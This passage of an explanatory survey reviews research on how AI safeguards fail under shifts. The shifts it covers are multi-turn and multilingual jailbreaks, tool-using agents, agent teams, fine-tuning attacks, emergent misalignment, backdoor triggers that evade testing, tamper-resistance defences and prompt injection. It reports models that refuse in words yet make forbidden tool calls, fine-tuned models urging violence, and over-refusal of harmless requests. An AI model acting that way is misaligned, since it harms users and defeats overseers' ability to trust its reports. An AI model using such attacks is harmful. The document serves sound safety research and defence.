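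Part of the Korean advantage came from the jailbreaks. When the researchers reduced the tasks to a plain request, the advantage became small for the closed models and reversed for the open ones. Some of the jailbreaks apparently worked best in the language they were written in. So a tester who knows only that the language has changed can't predict even the direction of the effect.

### Long conversations

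In August 2025, after reports of people turning to ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that the company's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not publish a failure rate or say how long a conversation had to be before this happened.

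The model's input changes during a conversation but its weights do not, so the word "degrade" could mislead. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and after hundreds of messages that text may be very unlike the short exchanges in which it learned to respond to a crisis. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar inside open models, where the signal behind refusal faded as harmless reasoning grew longer.

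Longer conversations are also more likely to include a violation simply because they contain more replies. If every reply had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the rules, 18% of conversations with 200 replies would include a violation, even if the safeguard never weakened. The effect on the user is the same either way, but to show that a safeguard weakens, a tester has to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in the same conversations.

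Models that rarely give harmful replies to single messages can still give them often under deliberate attacks that unfold over several turns. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven older commercial models in English and four African languages. With single translated messages, only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded a 10% rate of harmful replies in any language, whereas an earlier study had found a rate of 83% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski then replayed 55 conversations from a collection of successful human jailbreaks. In English, the rate of harmful replies ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

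The average across models was lower in isiZulu, at 49%, but the models also produced more gibberish. When native speakers corrected the translations and carried on the conversations themselves with three of the models, the figure rose to 62%, so some of the apparent safety had come from bad translation. The samples are small and the scripts were known to be effective, so the percentages do not describe ordinary long chats. They do show that fixing the weakness to single translated messages did not fix it for conversations.

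### From chat to tools

The change is larger when a model acts as well as writes. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 harmful tasks for browser agents, language models that read web pages and issue clicks and keystrokes. Each task also had a chat version. In one task, the agent had to use a webmail page to write to a particular address, persuading the recipient to reveal a social security number. In the chat version, the model only had to write the email's text.

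Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the chat tasks and 74% of the browser tasks. When people reworded the browser tasks to get around refusals, it attempted 98 of the 100, and o1-preview attempted 63. *AgentHarm* (2024) found a smaller gap between chat and tool use on its own tasks, where GPT-4o refused 72.7% of direct harmful requests in chat alone and 50.0% when it had tools.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models in finance, healthcare, education and law to see whether the difference persists for requests that a model refuses in chat. They wrote matched versions of each harmful request, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools, such as a patient-record lookup. They then used fixed rules to check each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as filling in a required approval field with an instruction to skip approval.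 The table excludes runs in which they added jailbreak-style pressure.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, share with an unsafe tool call | Same share, neutral system prompt | Same share, safety reminders in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
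| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R looks best mainly because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since only the tool versions of the requests name specific tools.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' internal states. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's internal state largely controls refusal, and they found a similar direction in each of the five models. When tools were available, the signal along this direction weakened in four of the models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call fairly well. But restoring the signal to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The weaker signal is therefore part of the explanation,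 and the rest is unknown.

Leading commercial models have the same problem. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six of them simulated tools and requests for data they should not access. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five, including GPT-5.2, did so in 21% to 33%. Claude's lead came largely from the 74% of its runs in which it made no tool calls at all. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%.

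Models sometimes refused in writing but performed the forbidden action anyway. This happened 219 times in roughly 4,500 runs even when the system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorised. When the prompt instead urged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with a forbidden tool call. A test based only on the final message would have counted all 211 as successes for the safeguard.

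The failure rates in this study need careful interpretation. Five of the seven scenarios in each field used a jailbreak technique, and in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so a cautious model that looked something up before refusing would have failed. The mismatch between words and actions is harder to attribute to the study's design. In one run, Claude identified the request as a manipulation in its reasoning and resolved not to go along with it, but then asked for four live passwords and keys on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. Those controls blocked the calls, but the study also included runs without any controls, where nothing would have stopped them.

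### From one agent to a team

The more parts a system has, the more tempting it is to rely on another part to catch a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five Claude models. In its two software tasks, nobody attacked the agents or asked them for anything harmful.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, because no program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety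 goal meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

A single agent did the whole job, while in the team, a project manager split it into eight pieces and gave each to a coding agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program, which means it missed 16 or 17 more patients in this test set. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

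A second task gave evidence against the idea that more capable models make worse teams. The agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while keeping out misinformation, and again the two goals conflicted. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17 points. So neither a model's behaviour on its own nor its behaviour in one kind of team reliably predicted its behaviour in another.

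Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd fail to help. An agent that writes one module may never run the finished program on patient data, and if it does notice missed cases, it may treat them as another agent's responsibility. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, and adjusting for those behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. This is a statistical association, and the model reading the transcripts could see how each run had ended, which could have biased its judgement. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

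The fixes that worked also support this account. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the single-agent range, but on the recommender it left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short.

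The researchers use the single agent's choice as their standard. One can fairly object that "safety" here is one side of a trade-off, and that a team which discharges more patients is meeting the budget it was given. But whichever choice is right, someone who tested one agent and then deployed nine would get a different choice from the one they saw in testing.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

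A separate classifier has its own training data and gaps. In the same August 2025 statement, OpenAI reported that the classifier had failed to block some content, usually because it underestimated the content's severity.

Lee and colleagues measured how well automated judges of harm transfer to new material. The judges were panels of three language models that decided whether an answer contained specific harmful details. The researchers compared the panels' verdicts with those of people using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are truly harmful with the share of harmful items that get flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The panel that did best on the original English material scored 0.882 there, but 0.754 on tasks that translators had fully adapted to the Korean language and a Korean setting.

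The Korean material could be judged, since the best panel for it reached 0.855. Some of the English panel's drop is probably a selection effect, because the best of many panels on a sample of 97 tasks owes part of its score to luck that won't carry over to other material. A third panel, chosen to work on all four versions of the material, scored at least 0.783 on each. These judges graded completed answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about filters that block messages as they arrive. On such filters, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites another 2026 study, which found that F1 dropped sharply when English-centred filters were applied to prompts fully adapted to African languages.

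If the program that labels answers is less accurate in Yoruba than in English, its errors may account for part of the measured gap between the two languages, or may hide a real gap. Lee and colleagues checked for this by comparing several panels' harm scores with human ones, and found that the choice of panel made little difference to their conclusions. Studies that use one small classifier and no native speakers lack this check.

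### Whether broader data and monitoring close the gaps

Developers can reply that none of these failures is permanent. Once they know about a shift, they can add examples of it to training and testing, and they can watch the system in use to find the next one. The theory supports them. Suppose a developer has labelled examples from the conditions of use and gives them weight α when scoring a classifier, with weight 1 − α for the old examples. Ben-David and colleagues show that the weighted error differs from the true error in use by at most

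(1 − α) × (½ *d*(S, T) + λ)

In the Zulu example, the distance term and λ together came to 22%. With α at 0.75, the shift can add at most 5.5 percentage points. But a developer with only a few Zulu examples must then rely heavily on a small, noisy sample.

The narrowing language gap is the best practical evidence for the reply, although the studies cannot separate the effect of multilingual safety data from that of better models. OpenAI's work on conversations about mental health offers more direct evidence. In September 2025 the company announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. The next month, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that OpenAI had retrained the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and that responses falling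 short of the desired behaviour had dropped by 65% to 80%. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI puts the model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at more than 95%.

How reassuring the 95% figure is depends on whether it refers to conversations or replies. If it refers to conversations, up to one in 20 still goes wrong. If it refers to replies, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 risky moments would include at least one bad reply about 64% of the time. OpenAI later added safety summaries, which are notes that remind the model of relevant safety context. With GPT-5.5 Instant, these improved safe-response performance by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Such large gains suggest that the earlier retraining had not fully fixed the problem.

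More safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Solar Open, one of the Korean models that Lee and colleagues tested, gave relatively few harmful answers but refused about 19% of harmless requests, more than any other model in the study. A developer who extends the training data to a new setting also has to include harmless examples from that setting, or the model may learn to treat the setting itself as a warning sign.

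Cartagena and Teixeira tested models with and without monitoring software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. With a neutral prompt, the software cut the rate at which private data reached the model's reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with it as without it, though the study could have missed a reduction smaller than about 10 points. The software therefore limited the damage without making the models themselves safer, and any action its rules didn't cover would still have gone through.

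Monitoring also depends on recognising failures, and a monitor trained on last year's chats may misjudge this year's agents. Monitoring works best against gradual, ordinary change, because last month's users are fairly representative of next month's. Past use is a poor guide to attacks, because attackers can switch to a new language or kind of task as soon as the old one stops working.

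## Safety training undone by further training

The jailbreaks and unfamiliar settings described so far did not change the model's weights. An attacker who can change them has an easier task, because refusal training is only an adjustment of the weights, which more training can reverse.

There are two ways to get this kind of access. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads sample conversations, the company trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer uses the copy without seeing its weights. The company controls the training method and can inspect the data. With an open-weight model, the attacker downloads the weights and trains the model on their own machines. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, the developer then cannot restrict access to the model or filter its inputs and outputs. The only safeguards left are those in the weights, which the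 attacker can alter.

### Ten examples for less than twenty cents

OpenAI began offering fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. Two months later, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training the model on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers removed most of its refusals, at a cost of less than $0.20. They assumed an attacker who could choose the training data but not the vendor's training method.

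To measure the damage, they sent the models 330 other harmful instructions, covering uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of replies with the top score before and after training, for GPT-3.5 Turbo and for Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat. (The starting figures vary because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset.)

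| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with nothing openly harmful in them, written to encourage obedience (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

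Fine-tuning searches for a change Δ to the weights θ that makes the supplied answers as likely as possible. If *u*ᵢ is the *i*-th request and *a*ᵢ its answer, it maximises

Σ log P(*a*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ; θ + Δ)

This sum covers only the ten harmful examples. The models nevertheless generalised from them to almost any harmful instruction, although a model could in principle learn those ten answers and still refuse other harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training had changed the models only superficially. The later finding that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of a reply is consistent with that interpretation.

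The results for Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday tasks, matter to customers with no bad intentions. The researchers trained Llama on each collection with Meta's recommended settings. They suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse, but their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a company that fine-tunes a chatbot to tutor schoolchildren can't rely on safety tests of the original model, because fine-tuning has changed it.

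### Narrow training that changes general behaviour

In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

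*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in the original work, in which Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the flaws in the code cannot be the whole cause. It seems to matter whether the answers look as if someone who means harm wrote them.

The effect also differs from losing the ability to refuse. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. The model began giving harmful answers to innocent questions, but its responses to a standard set of jailbreak requests showed no strong change. A developer who retests only a model's refusals after fine-tuning could therefore miss the problem.

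Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using flawed code and bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. A GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car advice told a user who needed money to rob a bank. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not produce misalignment. The team also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so this result suggests that the model already had some representation of a malicious character, which the training only strengthened.

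They found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. Amplifying one pattern of internal activity, which they call a toxic persona, caused misalignment in the original model, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. Similarly, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small group of such patterns throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

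Later replications show that the size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the field each model had trained on. If a model showed some behaviour at rate *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, they measured the shift as

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

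The shift is the deterioration caused by training, as a share of the most that was still possible. A rise from 20% to 60%, for instance, gives a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Training the models on good answers to the same prompts produced a shift close to zero.

Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its shift may be due to incompetence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method was applied to fewer of its parts than in the other models, so other methods may still affect it. The results also depend on which questions are used. On the eight questions that most studies use, the flawed-code dataset produced no misaligned answers on average across the eight models,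 even though the broader test detected an increase in discrimination.

The kind of training data also matters. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six fine-tuned models showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%, apparently because the training data also contained ordinary chat. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but questions and answers that a program generated from the same content did. Wang and colleagues also saw little of it with human-written data. Accidental misalignment therefore looks less likely with ordinary human text than the most dramatic experiments suggest, but these results are less reassuring for customers who train on another model's output.

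It is also unclear how easily a developer can reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on flawed code. Rao and colleagues at first needed only 40, and their model then seemed to resist being misaligned again. But their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could be misaligned again.

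### What a fine-tuning service can check

A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the customer's data, add its own examples and test the finished model. OpenAI was already screening training data in 2023, but as far as Qi, Zeng and colleagues could tell, none of their attacks triggered the screening. They told OpenAI about the results before publication and noted that the company might add protections.

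Better screening could have caught the openly harmful training data, but not the subtler kind. Of the 100 openly harmful answers in one of the study's training sets, three standard moderation tools each flagged between 17% and 27%, while GPT-4, given the usage policy, flagged all of them. But GPT-4 flagged none of the ten subtler examples that encouraged obedience, which weakened the model's safeguards almost as much. Screening also can't help with a dataset like Alpaca, which contains nothing harmful to flag.

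Adding safety examples to the customer's data helped but did not fully restore the model's original safety. After training on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply 91.8% of the time. When the researchers mixed in 100 safety examples, the rate fell to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 1,000 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 22.1%.

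Testing the finished model doesn't depend on spotting bad data, but an attacker can evade it by training the model to behave well until it sees a secret trigger. Qi, Zeng and colleagues built a model that gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests containing the trigger. An inspector who did not know the trigger would have found the model nearly as safe as the original.

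Wang and colleagues propose looking inside the model instead. In their experiments, the toxic-persona pattern distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and it sometimes revealed misalignment before the models' sampled answers did. Checking for the pattern could help a service catch accidental damage. Whether it would expose a deliberately hidden trigger is much less clear, since the pattern might stay inactive until the trigger appears. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which supposed cures for emergent misalignment only hid it, so the models passed standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts.

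### A claim of durability and its retest

None of these checks is available once the weights are public, and public models are not far behind the best private ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) put the usual lag at six to twelve months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind on December 3, 2026, based on general benchmark scores. Epoch AI (2026) estimated a longer gap for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By any of these estimates, a dangerous ability that a company guards closely today may soon be available in a model whose safeguards anyone can try to remove.

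Several groups have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which rehearses attacks during training. A program repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, checks the result and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. The developer looks for weights θ that minimise

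λ₁ · E[*L*_tamper(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · *L*_retain(θ)

The first term is small when the model stays safe, on average, after the simulated attacks. The second is small when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λs set how much each term counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the weights and could fine-tune them, but had only enough computing power for, say, 500 steps (updates of the weights). They left out jailbreak prompts and attackers rich enough to train a comparable model.

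"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" reports tests of TAR, a training method meant to keep safeguards in place after fine-tuning. The tests used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. On the biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, the unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%. With TAR it scored 28.1%, and after 26 different fine-tuning attacks it averaged 35.2%. The best of the four other methods tested averaged 61.3% after attack. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. A version of TAR meant to preserve refusals was much less effective. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

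Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then retested TAR's public model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their attacker could still only fine-tune the model, but could try more than once and choose different settings.

They first repeated three of the original attacks, five times each, changing only the random seed. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, with a score of about 45%. In the retest, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, close to the score of the unprotected model. The original figures were within the range of the new results, so they were not misreported. But an attacker can run the attack five times and keep the best model, so the best run is more relevant than a typical one.

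Modest changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed more consistently. Qi, Wei and colleagues explained that TAR seemed to rely on making the first few steps of further training unstable, so an attacker who kept those steps stable got past most of the protection.

Qi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on harmless data that its developers had meant it to remember. This data should have contained none of the knowledge the developers wanted removed, but the model's score on the biosecurity questions largely recovered. Training cannot restore facts that are in neither the model nor the new data, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. RepNoise, another defence in the study, failed in the same way after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples.

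The format of the questions could also change the test results. An earlier TAR model scored about 25% on the standard test, but above 45% when researchers put the same questions in Llama's normal chat format and read the answers from its full replies. A newer version fixed this, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. It also complied with harmful requests outside biology more often than the original did.

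TAR's developers had also summarised their results in a way that hid a weakness. The version that Qi, Wei and colleagues examined reported an average over 28 attacks. Only two of these used a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, and it largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is just 28%, but an attacker will use one of the two that work.

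That version also claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. A later version, which cites the retest, claims hundreds of steps and acknowledges that robustness varies against the kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare evaluating such defences to rating safes, where one certificate means that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They do not argue that the defences are worthless, and one that only prevents accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning could still be useful, provided its developers describe it that way.

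The assumption that attackers would fine-tune was also too narrow. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, bypassed TAR and another safeguard without fine-tuning, raising attack success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal state with far fewer resources. Defences are also hard to compare because studies use different attacks, threat models and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to fix this by running nine attacks on 21 open-weight models under a common procedure.

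### Leaving the dangerous material out

The TAR model could recover its knowledge because the knowledge was still there. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring such knowledge in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

Their filter first looks for documents containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. The strictest version deletes all of these documents, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a more selective version, a classifier reviews some of these documents and puts back those that seem harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss in the model's ability in unrelated subjects.

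The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the later-stage methods in the comparison. They also passed the test with harmless data that TAR had failed, since fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change their scores on the biothreat questions. The same test quickly defeated circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

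This is the strongest result of its kind here, but 10,000 steps is not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think getting good training data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. The benchmark that supplied their questions and attack data cost more than $200,000 to develop, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need.

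An attacker may not need to train the model if the missing information is available elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage in the prompt containing the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Filtering removes particular facts but leaves the model able to use them when they appear in its prompt. An agent with a search tool could therefore look up what the filter removed. The researchers add that a person could often use the same search tool directly, in which case the model may contribute little.

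Circuit breaking did better on this test because it interferes with how a model handles such material, even when the material is in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection. But no model in the study, even with both defences, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage.

The experiments used small models without chat training and measured knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how long filtering would protect a leading model. Filtering also does not seem to work for every kind of harm. Models trained on text without toxic content have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against harms that require specific knowledge than against harmful tendencies. A model needs particular facts to help with a pathogen, and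 those facts appear in only a small share of documents, but it can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without any rare knowledge. If they are right, filtering out biology will do little against emergent misalignment, which changes how a model behaves more than what it knows.

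## Rules in the prompt, and twelve defences retested in 2025

A company that builds a product on a language model often relies on rules in the system prompt instead of changing the model's weights. A bank might tell its assistant to ignore any instructions it finds in an email.

### Why a written rule is only a request

When the assistant reads an email, the bank's software joins the system prompt, the customer's message and the text of the email into one sequence of tokens. The model then calculates

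P(next token | system prompt, customer's message, email)

for each token of its reply. Nothing in this calculation makes the bank's text binding. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but they belong to the same sequence, and they matter only because training has taught the model to respond to them. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that forge these markers inside a tool's output, so that the model gives an outsider's words the weight of a more trusted source.

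David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him. Websites once had a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a site pasted a visitor's input straight into a command, the visitor could type something the database would execute. Parameterised queries solved this by keeping the input separate, so the database never interprets it as a command. A language model has no such separation, because the recruiter's request and the CV are both just text for it to continue.

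### Marking, repeating and ranking

One defence, Spotlighting, marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text more clearly by adding special delimiters and telling the model what they mean. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Both add text to the same sequence, so they still depend on the model to follow that text as intended.

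Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, tried to make that cooperation more reliable through training. They ranked the system prompt as most trusted, then the user, then web pages and other tool output. The model should follow a less trusted instruction when it fits with the more trusted ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

They trained the model on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts at different levels of the ranking. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the less trusted one.

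This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo 63% more resistant to attempts to extract its system prompt and more than 30% more resistant to jailbreaks, although the new training data contained no jailbreaks. It also worked much better than explaining the ranking in the system prompt. However, the model became more likely to refuse harmless messages that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still work.

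OpenAI later added a level for developers, between the system prompt and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the whole ranking as an exact rule. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that would satisfy source *i*, starting with the most trusted. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any reply belongs to both sets, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

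Suppose the system prompt forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in Spanish. If the user asks for the PIN, no reply satisfies both, and the model should disregard the request. A program that could calculate which replies satisfy each instruction would enforce the system prompt's priority over the user's request. Training only makes the model likely to behave as if it had done this calculation.

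### How reliably models follow the ranking

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, February 2025) reported that six leading models could not consistently prioritise the system prompt over the user, even when the two disagreed only about formatting. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026) was a much larger test, which ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts five times each. A model passed if it upheld the more trusted instruction. The conflicts were either between the user and the system prompt, with the system prompt more trusted, or between text returned by a tool and the user, with the user more trusted.

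| Model | System prompt upheld against user | User upheld against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok's results show that a developer cannot infer one column from the other. The averages also hide differences between kinds of rule. On average, the models resisted tool output that tried to make them disclose information 80.3% of the time, but resisted output that tried to change the language or format of the answer only 49.8% of the time. Even the simple rule "call no tools" held against users in only 53.2% of cases.

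Stronger wording helped some models a lot. Grok upheld the user's instructions 31.0% of the time with no warning about tool output in the system prompt, and 88.9% of the time with a detailed warning. The same warning had no visible effect on Qwen, which stayed at about 5%. So a company that copies a well-tested prompt from one model to another may lose most of the protection it provided.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that when the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, the small model Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and that its internal state indicated in advance which it would follow. By altering that state, the researchers raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. They did this for only four conflicts, all about matters such as format and style.

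### Whether prompt injection can be prevented

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. He advises designers to assume that the model will sometimes be tricked and to limit the damage, above all with ordinary software that constrains what the system can do. He also warns buyers about products whose vendors claim they "stop" prompt injection, and says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

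Because a model only predicts tokens, nothing in its design guarantees that it will rank its sources correctly. This argument supports a limited conclusion, since a model could still make mistakes so rarely that the missing guarantee hardly mattered. Whether any model is that reliable has to be tested by experiment, and the results depend heavily on how the experimenters attack it.

For example, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking by having another model invent new attacks on it throughout training. The share of a fixed set of prompt injections that it resisted rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack it on simpler tasks, such as getting it to say a banned word, and let them refine their attacks. The testers had succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model, but on 11.7% with the retrained one, where they averaged 52 attempts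 per task.

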